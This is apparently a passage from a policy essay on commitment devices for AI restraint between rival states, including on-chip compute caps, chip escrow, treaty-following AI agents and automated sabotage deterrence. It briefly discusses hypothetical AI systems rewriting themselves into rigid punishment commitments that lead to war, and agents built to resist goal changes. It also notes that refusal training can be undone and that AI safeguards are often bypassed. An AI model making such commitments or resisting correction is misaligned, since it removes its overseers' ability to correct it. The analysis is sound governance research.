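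People in laboratories also behave less selfishly than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided 12 euros. A proposer suggested a split and a responder accepted or rejected it. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject any offer below a figure of her choice. A selfish responder would demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 he could have had anyway, but responders asked for about half. When both players could bind themselves at the same time, responders kept even closer to half, and proposers bound themselves to half as well. In the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal, unlike when nobody could commit.

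However, a cap on AI training has no obvious midpoint, unlike a sum of 12 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which knowing about the proposer's commitment didn't change what responders committed to. So the danger of deadlock doesn't seem to restrain people much. They may avoid deadlock mainly because they share an idea of what is fair.

### Commitment races

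Two parties that want only what is fair can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two highly capable AI systems that each think briefly about bargaining and then rewrite themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, they are locked into all-out war when they meet many years later.

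In his example, the two systems use different formulas for a fair split. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B again have 6 points to share, but B's smaller industry can never gain more than 3 from the agreement, while A could gain all 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 3, because 3 × 3 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 4 and B 2, which is two thirds of the most each could gain. If A has bound itself to refuse less than 4 and B to refuse less than 3, their demands add up to 7 points, so no split of the 6 satisfies both.

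The two systems could have avoided the war by learning about each other before they committed. But Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have a strong reason to commit early. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they will give in to a credible threat themselves unless their reputation matters enough. An agent that learns of another's commitment will therefore adapt to it, so each wants to commit before it learns anything, and they make their most important decisions when they know least. An agent that commits today without knowing about another's commitment yesterday can still have the advantage, just like the bargainer who can't receive letters.

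Kokotajlo argues that even a clever system might not see the bad outcome coming, and so might fail to choose a more sensible commitment. It would weigh the value of thinking longer against the value of committing sooner, and might stop thinking too soon. A system wiser than any human could still make this mistake if it committed early in its development.

Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that people can't just decide to be bound for life, but an AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its code. It might also find it easier to prove that it had done so, and be harder to retaliate against. And humans do fight when there is no authority above them, as is the case with states. A further objection is that any system taken in by this argument would fall for many other silly arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true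 but gives no other answer.

Kokotajlo states these claims strongly but holds them weakly, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one. No one has observed such a race between AI systems. Governments are also unlikely to enter one, because they decide slowly, meet the same rivals repeatedly and can usually repeal what they pass. But a lock in a chip would give a government some of the power to commit that makes the AI systems he describes dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of many AI systems dealing with one another. It suggests several lines of research, including limiting the power to commit and keeping humans involved.

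A delay before commitments take effect would weaken the reason to hurry. Suppose A and B agree that any binding law about the cap must be public for 90 days before it takes effect, and that two incompatible laws cancel each other. Passing a law without knowing the other side's plans then achieves nothing, because the other side has 90 days to pass a law that cancels it. Without the cancellation rule, the delay would only postpone the contest, since each state would wait for the other to withdraw its law.

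### "I restrain if you do"

A commitment doesn't have to fix what a state will do. It can fix how the state will respond. With the yearly scores for the cap, A's possible commitments lead to very different results if B sees them before it chooses:

| A commits to | B's best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back whatever B does | Race | A −4, B 5 |
| Racing whatever B does | Race | A 0, B 0 |
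| Holding back if B does, and racing if B races | Hold back | A 3, B 3 |

Schelling analysed a similar game and noted that a commitment like the last one has to be both a threat and a promise. A must bind itself to race if B races, or B will cheat. A must also bind itself to hold back if B does, because otherwise B would expect A to take the 5 and would race. One such commitment is enough if A can wait to see what B does. Schelling concluded that if both must act at the same moment, both have to be able to make enforceable promises.

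A promise to hold back only if the other side has promised the same can be circular. If A is bound only if B is bound, and B only if A is, the promises are consistent with both being bound or with neither being bound.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way out of this circle, which he called program equilibrium. Each player hands in a computer program to make its choice, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose A and B both hand in a program with the rule "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise race." The programs match, both hold back, and each state scores 3. If A hands in anything else, B's program races, and A gets at most 0. Neither state gains by changing its program, even if the game is played only once. The circle disappears because each program only compares two texts and never has to predict what the other will do.

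*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) sets out a general model of conditional commitments that also avoids the circle. Each player picks a device that specifies in advance what that player will do, depending on which device the other picks. The paper proves that in a two-player game, suitable devices can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. A and B can each guarantee themselves 0 by racing, so an agreement worth 3 to each is possible.

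Many other outcomes are also equilibria. If both states held back in four years out of seven, and A raced while B held back in the other three, A would average about 3.86 and B exactly 0. Suitable devices could support this arrangement too, and mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. Conditional commitments can remove the temptation to cheat, but A and B still have to bargain over terms, and they still risk making incompatible demands.

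These results also depend on what each side can verify. B's inspectors would have to establish that A's locks are genuine and, if a lock is conditional, check what it does when the condition fails. They could send a sample of A's chips a signal that B's lock was gone and see whether the chips were released, then restore the original signal and see whether they were capped again. A would have to run the same test on B's chips. Neither state can be allowed any way to act outside the device, since a program that holds back doesn't restrain an owner who has a second set of chips.

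Tennenholtz's matching rule is also brittle. If A's and B's chips ran the same software and compared digital fingerprints of it, one state could install a security patch a day early, and the other's chips would respond as if the first state had cheated. A cut cable could also cause a failure. If A's chips stay capped only while B's chips report that their own lock is in place, losing that signal could release A's chips, and B's chips would then release themselves in response. A and B would need a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, in which inspectors could check whether the other side's lock was still in place.

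A and B could also bind themselves in small steps. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first may be cheated. If they divide the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. A and B could each lock a tenth of their data centres at a time. If the loss from being cheated shrinks in proportion, A risks 0.4 at each step instead of 4. But if a third of a country's chips is enough for a decisive run, the first six steps prevent nothing, and nearly all the risk comes in the last few.

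### The gap between announcing and switching on

A state can't install a lock in every data centre overnight, and its rival will know the locks are coming. Schelling pointed out that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the forbidden act before anyone makes the threat. If the act is under way and can't be stopped by then, the threat can't deter it and only makes the disaster certain. If A and B announce that locks will come into force in two years, each has two years to train the largest system it can.

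They can reduce this danger by applying the cap from the day they announce it, enforcing it with inspectors and ordinary penalties until the locks are ready. The agreement would also need a rule for runs that had already started. Without one, the locks might destroy a run that was legal when it began, and every company would hurry to start a run.

A much worse reaction is an attack. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in a 2006 article why states may fight even when neither misjudges the other. Patell and Guest call his work a canonical example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict.

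Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If B attacks now, it has a 60% chance of winning everything for both years, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to B and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to A. The total is 180, while peace is worth 200, so both would prefer some peaceful divisions to war. But A is growing stronger, and next year B's chance of winning will be only 5%. Fighting for 100 would then be worth less than nothing to B, so A will have no reason to give it anything. The most A can offer is the whole 100 this year. That is less than 110, so B attacks.

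A would promise B 10 points of next year's 100, because that would leave it with 90 instead of the 70 it expects from a war. B doesn't believe the promise, because by next year A will have no reason to keep it. If B's chance of winning next year were at least 20%, it could still get those 10 points by threatening war, and there would be no attack.

An irrevocable device can make this problem better or worse. Once switched on, a doomsday machine that only A controlled would take away B's power to threaten A, just as A's growing strength does in the example. The weeks before then would be B's last chance to use that power, which is why Kahn's remark about provocation matters. A device that guaranteed B its share of next year's gains would serve as the promise that A can't otherwise make. So the rival's reaction depends less on how frightening the device is than on whether the rival expects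 to be better or worse off once it is working.

A could build its device in secret and announce it only when it worked. That might prevent an attack on a doomsday machine before it was finished, but it wouldn't work for a chip lock, because B has to inspect the lock before relying on it. A and B could instead install their locks switched off, let inspectors test them, and turn them on in all the large data centres on the same day.

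Nobody knows how likely a preventive attack over AI would be. Patell and Guest note that researchers who have considered it disagree dramatically. If B expects a long and close competition, it will expect its chances next year to be much the same as today, so it has no reason to start a war.

### Binding one side or both

The chip lock binds both states, but A could start by binding only itself. If A bound itself to hold back unconditionally, this would work only while B's leaders feared racing alone enough to hold back too.

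A one-sided conditional commitment is safer. A could cap its own chips and build in a rule that releases them if sensors show that B has exceeded the cap. B doesn't have to sign anything, so the plan can't fail in negotiations. If A needs nine months to restart its large runs, B gains 1.5 by cheating (nine months at 2 points a year) and then loses 3 in every year of racing that follows. Most governments wouldn't cheat on those terms. But A would lose 5.25 in those nine months, and if nine months were enough for B to win a decisive lead, the release would come too late. The main advantage of binding both sides is that a lock on B's chips would stop the run itself.

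Politicians in A may still complain that binding their own country is a gift to its rival. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to American restraint by saying that the United States would be restraining itself for its own benefit, because a war with a comparable power would be extremely damaging even if it won. They add that at some points in the Cold War the United States deliberately designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

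Kahn's criminal code is one-sided, because the state that writes it commits itself only to punishing the other. The Soviets gain nothing from it and face a new risk of being destroyed through a misunderstanding, so they have good reason to build a machine of their own. With the chip lock, B gets A's restraint in return for its own. B might still object to the terms, but it would lose A's restraint if the arrangement collapsed.

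### States outside the agreement

A third state, C, can spoil an agreement between A and B that it never joined. Suppose C is five years behind them. While A and B keep to the cap, C catches up, and after that they are both holding back while C races.

A and B could add a clause that lifts the cap if C exceeds it. C could then end the agreement with a single run, and might do so deliberately if it hoped that a race would exhaust A and B. They could instead sell advanced chips to C only with the lock built in. This would work for as long as C couldn't make comparable chips itself, but it would give C a new reason to learn how. C might also see a cap written by the two leaders as a way of keeping it in third place.

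It would be better to have C in the agreement, but a state whose signature the others need can demand more in return. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, a theoretical paper, studies groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any deal that gives them too little. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the possible gains. Equilibria without waste exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. If a deal needs only a majority, or a larger fixed share short of unanimity, no equilibrium is wasteful. The others can then leave out a state that demands too much, so it has less to gain by committing to the demand.

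A state would therefore find it harder to demand concessions in return for signing if a treaty took effect once eight of ten states had signed, rather than all ten. This remedy does not work against A or B, because an agreement that lacked either one would be pointless, whatever the voting rule. It could work against the eight smaller states, provided none of them could reach the cap alone.

Outside states could also make the commitment firmer. A and B can drop the cap whenever both use their keys, because each can release the other from its promise. Schelling noted that a threat, by contrast, has to be a commitment from which the adversary can't release the threatener. If a group of other countries held a third key, A and B could no longer agree between themselves to a race that harms everyone else. But those countries could then demand concessions for turning their key if the cap became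 harmful. Requiring only a majority of the group to turn it would prevent any single government from holding out for concessions.

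## Testing five proposals for automatic AI restraint

The chip lock is an invented example, but researchers have proposed several devices that would hold states to restraint in AI. Nobody has yet used one to bind a state. Anyone offered such a device faces the same questions as A and B: what temptation it removes, whether the other side can see it and believe in it, how much damage its response does, how often it will act by mistake, how long it lasts and who can end it, and how the other side will react.

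### A training cap inside the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to the chip lock. Every advanced AI chip would be sealed in a case with a small second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor would count the chip's calculations and attach a signed receipt to each result. In a large training run, thousands of chips pass results to one another, so each processor could use the receipts to add up the computation behind the results it receives. It would block any step that would take the run over the cap.

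The chip's design would be public, so that rivals could search it for hidden switches. If someone broke into the case, the chip would erase its secret keys. Its makers could also have it burn out its fuses, so that it never works again.

A and B's lock punishes a violation by shutting down all of a state's large data centres. This design just blocks the forbidden step, so the violator loses only the run. Of the questions on the list, it handles temptation best, because it removes the option and so needs no penalty that grows with the potential gain.

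Mistakes also do little harm, because if a processor miscounts, one run stalls until engineers find the fault. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want false alarms to be rare but don't estimate a rate. A false alarm in the case's sensor could ruin a chip permanently. But each sensor would work alone and take no outside signals, so an enemy couldn't set them all off from a distance.

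An owner could bind his chips to a rule for a fixed period and renew it well before it ran out, so that a failure to renew would warn the other side. For a treaty, Aarne and Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that a group of states should hold the keys. All of them would have to sign any change to the rules. The rules would expire after perhaps three months unless a majority of the group extended them, and on expiry the chips would stop or allow only small jobs. The group would need at least three members. If A and B were the only two, a majority would mean both of them, and either could hold the other's chips hostage by refusing to sign an extension.

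A simpler version of the design uses licences that lapse unless someone renews them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The licence has to lapse by default because a chip's owner can block any signal ordering the chip to stop. A fault in delivering the licences would therefore also slow chips whose owners had broken no rules.

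The outcome also depends on which governments must sign a licence. If all of them must, B can close A's data centres by not signing. If one signature is enough, A can keep its chips running by signing its own licence. Neither rule works with only two states, so other countries would have to issue the licences.

The design fails on visibility, at least for now. B can learn from a public design what A's chips should contain, but B still has to verify that the real chips match it and that A has no others. The chips also detect only part of what A is doing. A could train several networks just under the cap as modules of one larger system, and no chip could detect that they belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect that the smaller modules would limit how capable the whole system could become.

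The worst case for B is a flaw that only A knows about. If A finds a way to unlock its chips and has a veto over updates, it can refuse to sign the repair and become the only state without a cap. Aarne and Petrie think that even this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips provided proof of what they had done but enforced nothing, because a state that caught its rival cheating could drop its own cap immediately. This would not hold if a few hours of cheating could decide the race, but they don't consider that plausible at present.

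Their estimate of when such an agreement holds leaves no margin. They find it stable if the first state to cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth about 1.5 times the present balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the present balance. For a government that valued winning at 3 times the present balance, cheating would be worth about 2.

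### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest suggest that a state could deposit something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke its promise. They were thinking of the American promise of restraint, but the same deposit could back a training cap. The third party would eventually have to return an ordinary deposit, and a state could wait until then to cheat. They therefore suggest AI chips, which a state could leave abroad indefinitely and still use remotely. If the state broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

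This arrangement is the easiest of the five to observe. B's inspectors can visit a building in the host country and count the machines. They don't have to search each chip for a secret override, because the host controls the door and the power supply. They could also check remotely that the chips were still there by timing each chip's reply to a nearby server. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the time it takes limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

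The deposit proposal fails because the threatened loss may be too small to deter. With the error rates used for A and B, a temptation of 2 requires a deposit worth 2.67 to its owner, and a temptation of 20 requires ten times as much. Patell and Guest fear that a deposit large enough to deter would be politically impossible. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or pledging things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government that expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to give up that chance to keep its artefacts. Chips are a better pledge because their value rises with the value of AI, but they go out of date, so A would have to keep sending new ones.

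An escrow is also not fully automatic, because someone in the host government has to order the seizure. That person can ask for better evidence first, so a broken sensor is less likely to cause a disaster. But A can threaten or bribe the host, and its threats will be most frightening if it has just gained a decisive lead. A might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone, so A would have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment.

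With a large part of A's computing power in its territory, the host might be tempted to demand trade concessions or military protection and to hint that the evidence of a violation was ambiguous. Using several small hosts would reduce this risk, but each would need guards, electricity and inspectors.

### Locking the violator's own assets

Automatic degradation removes the host. A and B's chip lock is one form of it. A device of this kind could lock a violator's weapons or financial networks as well as its AI systems. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a kill switch on the power supply of important military data centres.

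This design handles the size of the response best. The negotiators can choose which assets to lock, how long to lock them and how quickly the penalty fades. If A and B want a penalty of 2.67, they can work out how many weeks of idle data centres would impose it. If the locked assets are AI data centres, the penalty also grows as AI becomes more valuable.

A state could avoid the penalty by building new assets without triggers. Patell and Guest point out that the cost of replacements discourages this somewhat. They also consider making the construction of such assets a trigger. That would close the loophole, but the sensors would have to detect every undeclared factory or data centre, and mistaking a warehouse for one could shut down the country.

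False triggers are the worst problem with this proposal, especially when it enforces a commitment not to strike first. The sensors would have to determine who started a war while it was being fought. If B could fake the evidence, it could switch off A's military data centres and then attack. False triggers would therefore be most likely when they would do the most harm. The proposal is safer for enforcing a training cap, because locking commercial data centres costs A money but doesn't disarm it.

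Patell and Guest ask whether some body should be able to halt the punishment, as the UN Security Council could in principle have done with the sanctions on Iran. A false positive could be disastrous if nobody could halt the punishment, but a state that had become dominant might force the body to halt it. They leave the question open. A short delay before the lock acts would be one compromise for a cap, since a few days of extra training are unlikely to decide the race, though a few days would be far too long for a device meant to stop a war.

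### AI agents that obey treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building restraint into the AI systems themselves. A state would design its AI agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instructions, to follow orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For instance, an agent ordered to hack into another country's power grid would refuse if the treaty forbade it. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this a "self-executing commitment mechanism".

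They expect governments to use such agents for intelligence, logistics, research and military planning. Monitoring all that work would expose government secrets. If the agents refused forbidden tasks by themselves, rivals would have less need to watch each task. The treaty could limit attacks on critical networks, uncontrolled automated AI research or support for coups.

False triggers do less harm in this design than in the others. An agent that misreads the treaty refuses one task, and its government can ask a person to do it or take the dispute to a tribunal. An agent that can read legal language might also catch evasions that a simple counter would miss, such as splitting one large run into several small ones.

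The states could also change the treaty without replacing any hardware, if nobody had built the agents to resist changes. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss special courts and agreed rules of interpretation. They also argue that international law should treat the actions of a state's agents as the state's own, so that a government couldn't blame its software.

The proposal in its present form fails on visibility, because B can test the agents that A shows it, but A may use others. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Users have also repeatedly got AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Even if an agent obeyed the treaty perfectly, A's engineers could still start the forbidden run themselves. The agents would restrain A more only as AI took over more of the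 state's work, and only if all the agents doing that work were bound by the treaty.

The agents might also build their own successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help to build another only if the new one accepts the same limits. Compliance would be extremely hard to guarantee. The rule would also make mistakes harder to correct, because the developers would have deliberately reduced their power to change the systems' goals, so a badly drafted treaty would last as long as the systems did.

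### Automating the threat of sabotage

Rivals might instead try to stop one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states may soon deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The threatened actions range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres.

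Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a deterrence dynamic that may soon exist and that governments could make more stable. They deny advocating attacks. They do not propose automating MAIM, and in their version leaders decide whether to strike.

Someone may propose automation, though, because MAIM has the weakness that Schelling saw in massive retaliation. A leader who finds a forbidden project in a nuclear-armed rival country may prefer tolerating it to bombing it, and the rival can guess this. If sensors and software launched the sabotage, the rival couldn't count on the leader's reluctance. Automation would also save time if AI progress became so fast that a project could succeed before a cabinet could meet.

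Like the cap in the chips, this version deals best with temptation. If the attack works, the cheat loses the project that was supposed to give it a lead, however large the prize. But a larger prize would also give the cheat more reason to build deeper bunkers and better defences.

Critics object even to the version that leaves leaders in charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. The precedents it cites include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, but neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to respond with.

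*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, over time, better surveillance may make covert sabotage of AI projects infeasible, and the projects may become very hard to attack over a network. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of ballistic missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable. In an automatic system, each improvement in a rival's defences would push the programmed response closer to a missile strike, without anyone reconsidering whether it was still worthwhile.

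Specifying the trigger is as difficult as writing Kahn's criminal code. Software would have to decide that a rival's project was about to become dangerous, using stolen documents, satellite pictures and guesses about unseen research. If it were wrong, it would strike an innocent nuclear power. Suppose that each strike had a chance *e* of leading to a nuclear war in which each state lost 1,000. If A and B each ran such a system with a false-trigger rate of 5% a year, each would expect to lose about 100*e* a year. If *e* were above 3%, that loss would exceed the whole benefit of restraint, even ignoring the damage from the strikes themselves.

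The design therefore fails because of how the other side would react. A rival that knew about the system would have reason to attack it before it was switched on, to build one of its own, or to launch its weapons early for fear of losing them. The system also has no agreed end, so it would last as long as either side was afraid.

Aarne and Petrie propose a milder alternative, in which each group of states could shut down much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences that the others' chips need. They expect states to use this veto rarely. Its main purpose would be to let a state that was falling behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. A state might misuse the veto in unrelated disputes, but a mistaken shutdown is far easier to undo than a missile strike.

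### The five designs compared

The table gives a rough judgement of each design on the six questions. "Best" marks the question a design handles best, and "fails" marks the one where its failure would be enough to reject it as things stand.

| Design | Temptation | Visibility | Size of response | False triggers | Duration and exit | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap inside the chips | Best | Fails | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
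| Chips held abroad | Weak | Best | Fails | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| Automatic degradation | Mixed | Weak | Best | Fails | Mixed | Mixed |
| Treaty-following agents | Weak | Fails | Good | Best | Good | Good |
| Automated sabotage | Best | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fails |

Of the five proposals, automated sabotage comes closest to a doomsday machine. The resemblance is slight if the system can only launch cyberattacks on data centres, which kill nobody. A system that can order strikes on a country with nuclear weapons is much closer, because that country decides how to respond and its response has no reliable upper limit. Such a system also endangers the state that built it and billions of people outside the quarrel, and nobody can step in before it acts. The other four designs confine their direct damage mostly to the state that accepted the limit, although a device that disarmed a state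 in the middle of a war could also lead to catastrophe.

The most automatic designs do not come out best in the table. Chips held abroad and treaty-following agents do well on false triggers because people can still correct an error. That human control also makes them weak on temptation, since a government can put pressure on the chips' host or assign an agent's task to a person. A combination could cover some of the gaps. A and B might use inspections to enforce a cap, keep some chips abroad as a deposit and use hardware enforcement only for the very largest runs.

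### How ready the technology is

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The deployable ones are mostly familiar measures, such as cloud companies' records, electricity monitoring, export controls and physical inspection of data centres. Chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering work but no new science. Counting calculations securely on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and building off-switches into hardware still need research. Ansari rates a system in which several governments must jointly approve a training run as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype.

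The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are therefore the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip already has some useful parts, including counters that record its calculations and a secure area for checking its software. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the security features don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically. As of Ansari's review, the secure area also couldn't cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every large training run.

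Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work, counting from when manufacturers begin serious efforts. That includes one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old chips to become uncompetitive. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, the change would be complete between about the middle of 2030 and late 2034. The two researchers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

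Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. The two ranges overlap, but Onni Aarne helped write both estimates, so they aren't independent. Petrie and Aarne also discuss options that could arrive sooner, such as modifying a server's network card or changing the software built into existing chips, but a determined government could defeat these more easily.

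How secure the chips must be depends on their purpose. Ansari argues that they only need to show signs of tampering, just as nuclear inspectors look for evidence of cheating and don't try to make it impossible. An intelligence agency could open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be far too expensive. The greater danger is that someone secretly adds a flaw to a whole production run at the factory.

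That standard is enough to prove what a chip has already done. But according to Petrie and Aarne, a promise about the future needs a chip that disables itself before an attacker can remove the rule. An irrevocable commitment therefore needs this more difficult technology. If the chips only showed signs of tampering, A could break all its locks on the same day and accept that B would find out.

The whole approach may also become less workable over time. It relies on very few companies being able to make advanced chips, so that governments can reach nearly all the chips through a few factories. Ansari warns that China's investment in its own chip industry may end this concentration before the hardware is ready. Developers are also learning to train models across distant sites with little communication between them. They have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way over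 ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest systems.

### What MIRI's draft treaty leaves to people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much stricter than the cap between A and B, but far less automatic. Its drafters describe its numerical limits as guesses that need further study. They expect governments to negotiate the text and probably divide it among several agreements. They also think inspection details might go into separate documents, as they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where each country settled its own inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

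People would also make the main decisions once the treaty was in force. Officials would adjust the limits and decide whether the evidence against a state justified sanctions or an attack on its hardware, so sensor readings would not automatically trigger a cyberattack.

A related text shows why such a treaty would be hard to automate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces the opening article of a draft treaty while examining the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The article forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It also asks members to help, or at least not hinder, one another's "reasonable measures" against countries outside the treaty. Although a chip can count calculations, it can't decide whether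 a new training method materially advances toward ASI or whether a blockade is reasonable.

If people make these decisions, somebody can look at the evidence before anyone acts, which avoids Kahn's worst objection. But the threat of force against a nuclear power remains hard to believe. The paper that reproduces the article also notes that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty as the best remedy, or for adopting it now.

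### The politics in October 2026

Governments have not yet agreed to anything like these designs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report of the signing.

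A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune that month. The next exchange is due by November. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

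None of these steps removes a choice from any government. The American companies can withdraw from the accord, and Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The incident channel is still useful. If A's sensors falsely detected a violation, a telephone line that officials already knew how to use could prevent a quarrel. The two states would also need a similar channel before installing a device with a waiting period, because the waiting period helps only if they talk during it.

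### Would any state accept such a device?

The obvious objection is that no powerful state would let a machine overrule it. Patell and Guest, who describe two of the five designs, think it very unlikely that the United States would give up its sovereignty in this way today, and not obvious that it should. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because it would give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, power over everyone else's data centres. The IAEA can inspect a nuclear reactor with its owner's consent but can't shut it down remotely.

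Petrie and colleagues partly agree. The original idea was a fully automatic system in which the chips would check every rule themselves and report to nobody. They now consider key parts of that system infeasible, at least in early versions, because no chip can detect its user's intentions, rivals would still want inspections, and governments might regard binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

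Aarne and Petrie reply that governments would consider such a scheme only if they were convinced that AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology. Such governments would impose some kind of control anyway, and the United States already restricts and monitors exports of advanced chips. The choice would then be between kinds of control. Chips that several states governed together, and that revealed only whether their owner had obeyed the rules, might be less intrusive than foreign inspectors with access to everything.

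This is a good reply to the objection that states would never accept monitoring, but a weaker defence of devices that nobody can switch off. Fear gives a government a reason to watch its rivals, and also a reason to keep its own freedom to act in case a rival cheats or the device fails. Some states put locks on their nuclear weapons, but Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individual officers and leave the state able to fire.

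Opinion could change quickly after a disaster, and a government that refuses a permanent lock today might accept one that expires after a year. Chip buyers also have less choice than chip makers. If the leading producers sold only chips with built-in guarantees, many countries would probably accept them rather than go without advanced chips. That would spread the technology, but it would not show that the two strongest states were willing to bind themselves, and the devices are meant to prevent a race between those two.
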